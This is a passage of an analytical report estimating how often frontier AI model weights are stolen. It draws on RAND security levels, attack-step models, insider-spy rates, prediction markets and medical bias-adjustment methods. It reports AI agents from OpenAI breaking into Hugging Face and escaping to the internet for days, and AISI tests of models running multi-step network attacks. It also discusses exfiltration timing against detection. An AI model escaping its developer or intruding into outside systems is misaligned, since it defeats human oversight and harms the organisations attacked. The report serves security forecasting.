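### The warning about detected thefts

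RAND warns that an analysis based purely on detected operations "would systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency" of advanced methods. It says that most well-resourced intruders stay hidden for years, and that many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

This is evidence about the disclosure share *d*. If "vast majority" means at least 80%, then *d* is at most 0.2 for attacks of this kind, and counting attacks that nobody noticed would lower it further. Dividing the source-code rate of 0.025 by a *d* of 0.2 gives 0.125 thefts per firm-year, or a 12% chance that a firm has at least one theft in a year.

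That correction is probably too large for the whole class, since Lapsus$ publicised its own thefts. RAND lists only six government security officials among its interviewees, so the testimony may come from a few people, and outsiders can't check it. The attacks the officials had in mind may also have hit government agencies, which can keep an attack quiet more easily than a company with shareholders. Still, the warning is a reason to estimate *d* separately for states, not to discard the counts.

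RAND gives other reasons why its assessment may be too low. The experts do not know every method, and states that have already built their tools spend little more on each new target. RAND also assumed that the thief was foreign, but a developer may find it much harder to protect itself if its own country's intelligence services use state power against it.

### Stealing ideas instead of weights

In July 2026 RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design choices that make AI systems materially better, such as a cheaper way to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels to match the five grades of attacker.

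The list has six more vectors than the one for weights, but the important difference is what the thief has to take. Weights are a set of files, while an insight may be in code, in a chat message or in someone's memory. A thief can sometimes get it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Dean compared the amounts of data, assuming a thief would need to take about one kilobyte of secrets a month, against two terabytes of weights. He put the ratio at around a million, although his figures give two billion.

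These differences affect which past thefts are comparable. Linwei Ding's files from Google and the stolen code from Microsoft are closer to stolen insights than to stolen weights, because each thief gained something from taking only part of the material. The source-code theft rate needs fewer corrections as an estimate for insights than for weights. But insight thefts would be harder to count, because nobody can say when a thief has taken a complete insight.

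Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the defences a company probably needs against a given attacker, but don't estimate how often insights are stolen. They leave the company to decide which insights are worth protecting.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts and steps

The French non-profit SaferAI has come closer to estimating a theft probability, although its aim was to estimate how much AI helps cyberattackers. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The result is the expected annual loss in money.

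To estimate the probability of success, they split an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They set baseline values, which assume little or no use of AI, from threat data, historical cases and expert review. The model therefore uses past attacks as evidence about each step, such as how often intruders gain initial access, rather than as a count of complete thefts.

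The same arithmetic works for weight theft if the analyst leaves out the damage. The values below are invented, and each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Factor | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Groups that would try to rob this developer | 5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.5 |
| Probability of reaching the servers that hold the weights | 0.2 |
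| Probability of staying unnoticed for long enough | 0.5 |
| Probability of copying out a complete set | 0.5 |

Together, the five groups make 2.5 attempts a year. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the expected number of thefts a year is 0.0625 and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 6.1%.

With a model like this, two analysts can see where they disagree, such as on how well the developer's servers are isolated or how many groups are trying to steal the weights. They can also adjust it for a particular developer, which they can't do with a simple count of thefts. But errors multiply, so if each of the four step probabilities is 1.5 times too high, the estimated theft rate is about five times too high.

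Counts of past thefts can be used to check the product. At 2.5 attempts a year, the source-code rate of 0.025 would mean that one attempt in 100 succeeds and becomes public. The invented figures above imply that one attempt in 40 succeeds, whether or not it becomes public. Assuming that thieves try equally hard for code and weights, the two agree if about 40% of successful thefts become public.

The number of attempts is probably the hardest factor to estimate. In a Delphi study by Murray and colleagues, nine security experts worked through one of the team's models, giving estimates, discussing their disagreements and then giving new estimates. Their estimates of how much AI changes quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, varied far more than their estimates of how it changes probabilities. If AI companies disclosed every known attempt on their weights, as Ro Khanna has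 requested, forecasters would have data on the number of attempts.

For the other models, SaferAI used language models as simulated experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, prints the instructions. The language model gets a description of one attack step, the attackers' baseline success rate, and a benchmark task to treat as the hardest that an attacker's AI could reliably solve. It must then give a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the new success rate, and criticise its own answer. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, which is little reason to think their estimates were better.

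SaferAI's published results don't include a probability of weight theft. Its risk models include ransomware by OC3 attackers and disruption of infrastructure by OC4 attackers, and the executive summary doesn't mention stolen AI models. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, so an analyst can use the method more safely than the values.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

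Dean wrote his forecast in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human researchers. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

He made RAND's levels more precise for weights. A developer reaches weights security level 3, for example, if it has a 95% probability of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal a frontier model within two months. This improves on RAND's "likely", which gives no number, but it is still a probability per attempt. A developer that just met the standard and faced ten independent OC3 attempts in a year would have a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of losing a model.

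Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, and that Google might be at level 3. His main reason was insiders, since he assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like these could interact with the weights in their daily work. These are an outsider's judgements, and the companies' security may have changed a good deal in the two years since.

Some of Dean's estimates drew on anonymous polls at workshops for security professionals. One poll asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports "strong consensus" that one would, which he takes as a sign that companies were far from secure against states. If that consensus meant an 80% probability over the 4.7 years from April 2025, and five developers shared the risk equally, the rate would be −ln(0.2)/(4.7 × 5) = 0.068 thefts per firm-year. That is between two and three times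 the public source-code rate. Public disclosure of about 37% of thefts would explain the gap.

The people at such workshops know more about the defences than almost anyone else, but they are also the most likely to have chosen this work because they think theft is likely. Nobody has checked their past predictions of similar thefts. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy would move their estimate towards the average of the reference class, but nobody knows how far.

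Dean explicitly used one historical frequency, the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. He assumed that about 0.5% of the leading American company's important staff were leaking secrets to a rival state, as spies or under coercion. He called this roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project share, which would mean about five spies among the 1,000. In his forecast, the share rises to 1% in 2026 as foreign governments take more interest, then falls as controls tighten.

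If each person with access is compromised independently with probability 0.5%, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is

1 − 0.995^n.

For 20 people this is 10%, for 200 it is 63%, and for 1,000 it is over 99%. A developer can therefore greatly lower this risk by giving fewer people access to the weights, which is one of RAND's main recommendations for SL3. Dean's polls fit the 63% figure fairly well, since respondents thought it plausible that a heavily screened group of 200 would include a spy or a coerced employee.

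But the Manhattan Project is a weak reference class. It is a single project, and people remember its spies because they succeeded. A base rate would also have to include secret projects where the Soviet Union placed no spies, whether or not it tried. Even if the project were a fair sample, five spies among 1,000 people would give a 90% interval of about 0.2% to 1% for the share of people who spied, using the Jeffreys method applied earlier to thefts. Differences between projects would make the true range much wider.

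The figure also measures staff compromise rather than theft. Dean applied it to people who know algorithmic secrets, which a spy can repeat from memory, unlike terabytes of weights. To estimate the probability of weight theft, Dean would also need the probability that a compromised employee could copy the files unnoticed.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027 and the American government finds out within a month. The scenario describes one possible future and doesn't give the theft a probability. As of early December 2026, the date was still weeks away. The quick discovery looks optimistic compared with the C-17 thefts, which took years to discover.

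### Which attackers developers promise to stop

Developers describe their security by the attackers it should stop, much as RAND does. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, wording that nearly matches RAND's description of OC3. Other developers have made no public commitment on security.

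RAND noted in 2024 that developers' safety policies often named a type of attacker without setting out concrete security plans. A commitment to stop attackers at RAND's OC3 level would cover a gang like Lapsus$ and an employee like Ding, but not the intelligence services that stole weapons designs. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

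Developers can also change their commitments. *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, published by Transformer, reports that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in 2026 and acknowledged that competitive pressure was part of the reason. An estimate that relies on a developer's promised level of security should therefore cover only a short period.

Developers' frameworks don't seem to rest on a base rate of theft, and their structure leaves little room for one. Murray and colleagues describe the usual framework as a set of if-then rules, under which a company applies certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. They argue that because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether that is enough.

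A company could reply that a promise to stop OC3 attackers is easier to audit than a promise to keep the yearly risk below 2%. An inspector can check whether employees need hardware keys to reach the weights, but can't tell from a single year whether the risk was below 2%. That seems a good reason to write commitments this way, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who also has to know how many attackers of each grade will try and how often "likely" turns out to be wrong.

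Critics of the companies don't usually cite rates either. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, argued that frontier developers were not protected against nation states that made them a priority target, and used the Google insider as an example. The speaker said the insider walked out with documents on "classified chip design", although the case was about trade secrets. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a speaker from Palisade, another AI research group, took a similar view but called the problem "quite solvable" because solving it needs no new fundamental science.

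### What the betting markets price

Some forecasting websites give probabilities for weight theft. On Manifold, people trade on questions with play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. Manifold's question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* stood at 41% in late May 2026, with 36 traders.

The question resolves to yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses, before 2027, that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the thief took the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must also have happened after the market opened. A theft that stays secret or is reported only by a newspaper doesn't count, but the theft of a small, old proprietary model would count.

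Two traders who bet against it put the chance at 25% and 18%, and explained why in comments. One described a "triple hurdle": an attack has to succeed, it has to reach the weights, and the company has to announce it. The other pointed out that the unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview had not taken its weights. Both comments are marked with a robot symbol, so the traders are probably automated accounts.

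The market price can be compared with the rates from past thefts because both concern thefts that become public. Four developers over seven months make 2.33 firm-years, so a price of *p* implies a rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/2.33 per firm-year.

| Source of the estimate | Chance over the seven months | Public thefts per firm-year |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 41% | 0.23 |
| First commenter | 25% | 0.12 |
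| Second commenter | 18% | 0.085 |
| Clean record of AI developers, Jeffreys prior | 6% | 0.028 |
| Source-code panel | 6% | 0.025 |

The table treats the two commenters' figures as estimates for the same seven months. Even the more sceptical commenter's figure implied a rate more than three times that of source code, and the market price implied a rate about nine times as high.

Traders could have had good reasons for this. The four developers had become much more prominent targets, the question covers all their proprietary models, and news of the Mythos case had come out in spring 2026. But the market was also very thin. One bet of 78 mana moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people believe.

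By 4 December 2026 none of the four developers seemed to have disclosed such a theft, and 27 days of the year remained. The probability of a disclosure in those 27 days is about 6.5% at the rate implied by the May price and 0.7% at the source-code rate. If the year ends without a disclosure, that will be only mild evidence against the market, because the chance of seven months without one was 59% at the market's rate, compared with 94% at the source-code rate.

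Another Manifold question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...*, stood at 50% in December 2025. Only three traders had taken part, with 107 mana between them, so that figure is almost no evidence of how likely such an attribution is.

Its rules are still useful because they show how many conditions a theft must meet to count. Someone must publicly attribute a successful theft to a sophisticated Russian group before 2030. The victim must have annual revenue above $500 million and must have trained the stolen model with more than 10^26 calculations. The thief must have taken either the complete weights or a saved copy from at least 70% of the way through training. A Western government or the victim's home government can make the attribution, as can a security firm or the victim itself if a major news outlet corroborates it. A news organisation's investigation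 can also suffice if it has several independent sources and on-the-record statements.

A theft could meet the definition of weight theft used here and still fail several of these tests. For example, the F-35 intrusions became public within about two years, but officials took longer to name the thieves openly. The question's background text also cites RAND's 38 attack vectors as a reason for concern. These show that a thief has many options, but a longer list would not by itself make theft more frequent.

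In the other market, the commenter who estimated 25% similarly used a date that Dean had chosen for a scenario as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026. The commenter noted that *AI 2027* had modelled a successful Chinese theft in early 2027, not 2026.

### Metaculus on OpenAI's agents

Metaculus users enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a community forecast. In September 2026, the forecast from 14 people was 7% on the question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*. The question resolves to yes if it is confirmed before 2027 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights.

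The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that the agents were on the internet for days before OpenAI noticed. Any weights they copied to an outside server could still be there.

The 7% can't be used as an annual theft rate, because it concerns one incident that had already happened. It combines the chance that the agents took weights with the chance that someone would confirm it by the end of the year. If the forecasters thought a theft had only a one-in-three chance of being confirmed by then, their 7% would imply a 21% chance that it occurred. The word "any" could also cover a fragment of a model, which doesn't count as weight theft here.

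Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would make public the weights of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had offered to researchers on request. The question opened in May 2022 and closed at the end of the year. The 57 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as no.

About two months after the OPT-175B question closed, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had also given to selected researchers. The forecasters were right about OPT-175B, and one resolved question can't show whether 1% was too low. But anyone who had used that figure to estimate the risk for Meta's next model would have been far too confident that it wouldn't leak. Only a count of leaks among a class of similar releases could have shown whether OPT or LLaMA was the unusual case.

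A broader Metaculus question asks whether the weights of any AI system from a frontier developer will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* listed it with six forecasters. The listing also shows 57% and 65%, but these seem to be default values in the entry form, not a community forecast. Because the question counts leaks, a careless release by a customer, as happened with Miqu, could resolve it as yes without any intrusion.

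### Has anyone pooled the classes?

No published estimate seems to have formally combined several classes of theft into one probability for model weights. SaferAI's method combines different experts' estimates into one distribution, and RAND's scores summarise its experts' opinions, but neither weighs counts of thefts from different industries against each other. Dean estimated the share of compromised staff from the Manhattan Project and took much of the rest from workshop polls. The traders on Manifold may have considered several classes, but the price doesn't show which ones or how much each contributed.

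## What should decide how much a class counts, and how is its rate adjusted?

An analyst who combines several classes of theft has to account for how each one differs from weight theft. When a difference biases a class's rate in a known direction, the analyst should adjust the rate. For example, spies' thefts of weapons designs often stay secret for years, so the known cases are an undercount and the rate should be raised. North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are harder to adjust for, because outsiders can't tell whether China wants model weights more or less than North Korea wants cash. Any change to that rate would be a guess, so the analyst should leave it alone and trust it less.

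The *rate adjustment*, *m*, corrects for differences whose direction and rough size are known. It is the class's observed rate divided by the implied rate of weight theft. If source code is twice as easy to steal as weights, *m* is 2, so the source-code rate of 0.025 thefts per firm-year implies a weight-theft rate of 0.013. The 90% interval changes from 0.009–0.059 to 0.005–0.030.

The *discount*, α, handles differences whose effect is unknown. It multiplies both the thefts and the firm-years, so the rate stays the same but the class counts as less evidence. With α at 0.5, three thefts in 119 firm-years count as 1.5 thefts in 59.5. The rate is still 0.025, but the interval widens to 0.006–0.080. The discount comes from medical statistics, where researchers supplement a new drug trial with data from old ones. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology*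 describes the usual version, in which researchers ignore the old data when α is 0 and treat them as part of the new trial when α is 1.

It is easy to reduce a class's weight when its rate should be adjusted instead. Suppose an analyst halves the weight of the source-code class because code is easier to steal than model weights. The rate is still 0.025, which is too high, and the analyst is only less sure of it.

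Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, argued that researchers combining medical studies of uneven quality should shift a result to correct for a known bias, and also widen the interval when the size of the bias is uncertain. Many differences between classes of theft need both corrections. Far fewer people can copy a model's weights than can read source code, but nobody knows how much harder this makes the theft, so the analyst should shift the rate by a best guess and then discount the class for the remaining doubt. Medical statisticians have started to combine adjusting and discounting too. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* describes methods that adjust for measured differences between old and new patients and also limit how much the old data count.

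Turner and colleagues also separate a study's rigour (how well it measures what it set out to measure) from its relevance to the question. A count of source-code thefts is less rigorous if it misses the secret ones, and even a perfect count would have limited relevance to weight theft because source code differs from model weights.

### How much is a doubtful class worth?

It is hard to justify a discount of 0.5 over one of 0.3. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a well-known scheme that weights studies purely by type, giving randomised trials 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. According to *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies*, regulators strongly discourage fixing an arbitrary weight for old data in advance.

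Turner and colleagues ask an expert for a range of possible bias that is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. They then calculate how much this uncertainty reduces the evidence. In a trial with 10 events in each group, a possible bias of about 10% either way leaves the equivalent of 9.5 events. A bias that could make a risk look up to twice as high or half as high leaves only 2.9.

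The same reasoning works for thefts. For a class with *k* thefts, the variance of the logarithm of the rate is roughly 1/*k*. Suppose the analyst thinks there are two chances in three that the class's rate, after any adjustment, is within a factor *f* of the right one. This adds (ln *f*)² to the variance, so the class is worth only

k / (1 + k (ln f)²)

thefts, and α is this number divided by *k*. The formula is rough when *k* is as small as 3, but it ties the discount to a claim that other people can dispute.

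| Rate probably right within a factor of | α for three source-code thefts | Thefts they are worth | Thefts that 207 cryptocurrency hacks are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The last column uses the 207 hacks of all kinds that TRM Labs counted in the first half of 2026. A class's size can't make up for a doubtful connection to weight theft. If its rate is only probably right to within a factor of 2, the class counts for at most about two thefts, however many it contains.

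The formula treats errors in either direction as equally likely. Medical statisticians have long made the same assumption about old trials. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes a model by the statistician Stuart Pocock in which the difference between old and new patients is random with an average of zero. If the analyst has reason to expect a difference in one direction, that expected difference belongs in *m*.

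### The classes side by side

The table compares the four classes on six features, with frontier model weights in the last column.

| Feature | Earlier AI models | Source code | Weapons designs | Cryptocurrency | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motive | Mostly sharing or publicity | Notoriety, extortion, spying, a rival business | Military advantage for a state | Money | Use without safeguards, a lead in research, resale |
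| Defender's strength | From start-ups to Meta | Strong, but thousands of staff have access | Mixed, with weak suppliers | Strong, but some assets must stay online | Strong, untested against states as far as anyone knows |
| Size of the asset | Gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | Up to hundreds of gigabytes | Tens of gigabytes to terabytes | 32 bytes, or no copying at all | Terabytes |
| Disclosure share | High for leaks, unknown for thefts | High for gangs, low for spies | Low, and years late | Close to 1 for large thefts | Probably low for states |
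| Quality of the denominator | Poor for small firms | Good, a fixed list of firms | Good for programmes, poor for firms | Fair, a chosen list of exchanges | 18 firm-years |
| Age of the data | 2022–2026 | 2015–2026 | About 2003–2013 | 2021–2026 | 2020–2026 |

No class resembles frontier weights on every feature. Weapons designs match best on motive and secrecy, but the data are old. The cryptocurrency data are recent and nearly complete, but the thieves' motive differs from that of someone stealing weights.

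The motives in the last column follow Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer could run it more cheaply. He sees more value in stealing a model that the developer hasn't released, especially if it would speed up the thief's own AI research. He also expects states to avoid publishing stolen weights, because it would hurt them diplomatically if the theft became known. These arguments are reasons to expect a low disclosure share for thefts by states, and to doubt that cryptocurrency thieves are a good guide to who will try to steal weights.

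Medical researchers have tried weighting studies by their scores on quality checklists. Turner and colleagues call this inadequate, partly because many items on a checklist may have nothing to do with bias, and partly because a score ignores the direction of the bias. Scoring the table, for example by giving a class that matches on four features out of six a weight of 0.67, would raise similar problems. Size and disclosure bias the rate in a known direction, so the rate can be adjusted for them. Differences in motive and the age of the data mostly have to be handled by discounting the class. Defender's strength calls for some of both, as the example of access to source code showed.

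### Thefts that nobody reports

Dividing the observed rate by the disclosure share *d* corrects for secret thefts, so here *m* equals *d*. The source-code rate is 0.025 if *d* is 1, 0.05 if *d* is 0.5 and 0.13 if *d* is 0.2.

No one seems to have measured *d*, so these three values are illustrations. The nearest evidence is on how victims learn of intrusions, and comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In its 2025 cases, the victim was the first to find evidence 52% of the time, an outsider told them 34% of the time, and the attacker told them 14% of the time. Firms needed somebody else to tell them about nearly half of these intrusions, so they probably miss others altogether. But Mandiant only investigates intrusions that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from its figures how many go unnoticed.

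For weapons designs, *d* should cover only the chance that somebody in government noticed the theft, because the count came from a confidential list and didn't depend on whether the victims wanted to go public. Large thefts of cryptocurrency need almost no correction.

A single *d* for the whole source-code class is too crude, because very different kinds of thieves committed its three thefts. The gang that stole from Samsung boasted about it, so *d* might be 1 for thefts like that one. It might be 0.2 for thefts by the Russian intelligence service that stole from Microsoft, and 0.5 for thefts by an insider like Linwei Ding. With these guesses, the three known thefts represent 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 actual thefts, and the rate is 0.067.

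### Two terabytes take longer to steal than one gigabyte

The size of a frontier model gives the defender more time to notice the copying. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, express this with a simple formula. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, and the copying takes *T* days, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is

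(1 − p)^T.

Copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days. If *p* is 2% a day, 63% of attempts finish undetected. Copying one gigabyte takes 17 minutes, so nearly all attempts succeed. Any days the thief spends finding the files lower both success rates by the same factor, so they cancel out. The size adjustment for a class of small files is therefore 1/0.63, or about 1.6.

We can roughly estimate *p* from how long intruders stay in a network before anyone discovers them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers, and intruders using one particular hidden program stayed for nearly 400 days. If the daily chance of detection is constant, each median implies a value of *p*.

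| Median time before discovery | Implied daily chance *p* | Chance of finishing 2 terabytes | Adjustment *m* for a 1-gigabyte asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 4.8% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 34 days (the 2% example) | 2% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 122 days (espionage) | 0.57% | 88% | 1.1 |
| 400 days (one hidden program) | 0.17% | 96% | 1.04 |

Size seems to matter a lot for ordinary criminals and very little for spies. An adjustment that treated all attackers alike would understate the danger from states.

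These values of *p* could be too high or too low. Mandiant's medians exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true *p* for a careful spy is probably lower. But terabytes leaving a server are easier to notice than a quiet intruder, so *p* could be higher during the copying. The copying speed matters as much as *p*. At ten megabytes a second, the thief in the 2% example has a 95% chance of finishing. If the developer limits outgoing data to a tenth of a megabyte a second, the copying takes 231 days and the chance falls below 1%. The formula doesn't apply to an employee who walks out with a disk.

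The next table combines the disclosure and size adjustments for each theft, using the guesses for *d* above and treating the insider like the North Korean IT workers.

| Known theft | Real thefts it stands for | Chance of finishing with 2 terabytes | Implied weight thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2022 (gang) | 1 | 32% | 0.3 |
| Microsoft, 2020 (state) | 5 | 88% | 4.4 |
| Google, 2022–23 (insider) | 2 | 88% | 1.8 |

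The total is about 6.5 thefts in 119 firm-years, or 0.054 per firm-year, which is about twice the observed rate. Two thirds of the total comes from one theft at Microsoft and a guess about how many similar thefts stayed secret. If *d* for states were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the rate would be 0.032.

This example still assumes that thieves would try to steal weights as often as they tried to steal code, and that they would get a complete copy as easily as they got part of a firm's code. The second assumption almost certainly makes the rate too high.

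### Have attackers or defenders gained more from AI?

All the weapons data and most of the source-code data come from before 2025. Medical researchers also worry about relying on old data. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* notes that patients in earlier trials may differ from today's because conditions have improved since.

AI has made some cyberattacks easier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% in later tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months,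 and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

Those test networks were small and undefended, and the model started inside them. AISI cautioned that its results don't show how models would do against defended systems. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI agents can get into at least one real company. But one case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and Hugging Face may be less well defended than a leading developer's weight servers.

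Defenders have gained from AI too. AISI reports that they have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how AI can help them harden systems and detect threats. Defenders may also get the best tools first. AISI points out that closed models are ahead of models anyone can download, which gives defenders with access time to prepare before attackers have the same abilities without the safeguards. Frontier model developers are in an even better position because they build the tools themselves.

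Mandiant's figures are also mixed. Victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but the median time before discovery rose from 11 days to 14. On average, attackers were exploiting flaws about a week before the software's maker released a fix. Kutscher nevertheless wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures.

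Rates from before 2025 could therefore be too low, because attackers have better tools and AI developers have become more attractive targets. They could also be too high, because firms have learned from attacks by gangs like Lapsus$ and can now use AI to look for their own weaknesses. The fixed panel of ten technology firms can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen. It has had no known theft in about 19 firm-years since the start of 2025, but there was a 61% chance of that at the old rate, and there would still be a 38% chance if the rate had doubled. Some recent thefts by spies may also not be known yet.

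Since it is uncertain whether the rate has risen or fallen, the age of the data is a better reason to discount the class than to adjust its rate. If the analyst thinks the old rate is probably still right within a factor of 2, the three source-code thefts count as about 1.2. An analyst who is confident that attackers have gained more should say so and set *m* to, for example, 0.5, which doubles the rate.

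### Is the base rate then only decoration?

With this many judgements, a critic could say that the analyst is choosing the answer and using the past thefts to make it look scientific. For the source-code class, if *d* is between 0.2 and 1, the size effect is between none and the 32% for ordinary criminals, and the effect of time is between half and double, the rate could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.25. That gives a 0.4% to 22% chance of a theft from a given developer in a year.

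The epidemiologist Sander Greenland made a similar complaint about quality scores in medicine, which he called a form of "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". The University of Bristol lecture slides *Investigating and dealing with bias in...* quote him and show the same trials sorted into high and low quality with 25 different scales. An analyst could find just as many ways to grade classes of theft. Villner and Bottai add that if experts are wrong about a bias, the adjusted result contains the same mistake.

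The critic is right about anyone who publishes only the final number, but past thefts still limit what an analyst can reasonably claim, because the analyst has to justify any departure from the observed rate. A 50% chance of theft in a year means a rate of 0.69, which is 27 times the observed source-code rate. Setting *d* at 0.2 and doubling the rate for time gives a factor of only 10, so the analyst has to justify another factor of 2.7.

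Writing the judgements down also lets other people challenge them one at a time. Ji (2026) makes this argument for drug trials in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. He argues that conventional trials also rely on prior beliefs, for instance when researchers guess the size of an effect to decide how many patients they need. Writing the prior down lets people debate those beliefs and test how much they matter.

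Turner and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when they re-analysed eight studies of an injection for pregnant women whose blood type could lead them to harm a later baby. Four assessors, who also wrote the paper, separately estimated the biases in each study. Their opinions differed, but not dramatically. The adjustments slightly increased the estimated benefit and almost tripled its variance, but there was still strong evidence that the injection worked. If the original evidence had been weaker, the same adjustments could have left too little to conclude that it worked.

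A forecast of weight theft is much harder to test against results. Peters and Eian (2026) write in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* that estimates of the likelihood of cyber losses remain largely qualitative. Their model predicts which computers will be involved in a security incident the following week, and they tested it on 952,770 machine-weeks from 23 organisations. Only 0.134% of those had an incident, so a forecaster who always predicted "no incident" would have been right 99.87% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a useless test for rare events. A better test is calibration, which measures whether events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but 18 firm-years are too few to run that test on weight theft.

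A developer can measure *p* by copying dummy files out of its own network and seeing how long its security team takes to notice. Replies to Ro Khanna's letters would help estimate *d*. Nobody has a comparable way to check how badly a foreign government wants a model, so that part of the estimate will rest on opinion for longer.

### Choosing the criteria before seeing the rates

An analyst who already knows that large exchanges have a rate of 0.054 and technology firms 0.025 can easily find reasons to prefer whichever number seems right. Turner and colleagues recommend that assessors judge a study's relevance without knowing its results, which requires only a description of what the study set out to measure. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the American drug regulator's draft guidance, advises companies to specify and justify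 their prior in advance. It also lists factors for deciding how much outside data to use, including the data's quality, their relevance and the design of the studies that produced them.

For weight theft, the analyst should first write down the definition of the event, the features to compare, and which of them will change the rate and which will only reduce the evidence. The analyst should then choose a range for each of *d*, *p* and *f*, with a reason, before counting the thefts. An analyst who already knows the counts could ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to fill in the comparison table and choose the ranges. Even that colleague will know that Bybit lost a large sum, but probably not how many firm-years passed without such a theft.

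The analyst should also publish the results for the whole range of discounts. Villner and Bottai describe a way to do this for medical studies, which is to calculate the combined result for every set of weights that seems reasonable and report the lowest and highest. Readers need to debate the value of α only if the probability of theft changes substantially across the range, for example between an α of 0.2 and an α of 0.7.

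## How are several classes combined into one prior?

After adjustment and discounting, each class of theft still gives its own estimate of the annual theft rate λ. A forecaster can combine these estimates into one prior in at least five ways. Several come from work on merging experts' opinions, which Genest and Zidek (1986) review in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and others come from medical statistics. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single process is best in all circumstances.

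An invented example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose class A had 3 thefts in 60 firm-years, a rate of 0.05, and class B had 6 thefts in 20 firm-years, a rate of 0.30. The average of the two rates is 0.175, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.122. Adding the counts gives 9 thefts in 80 firm-years, or 0.1125. Averaging the rates gives an estimate 56% higher than adding the counts.

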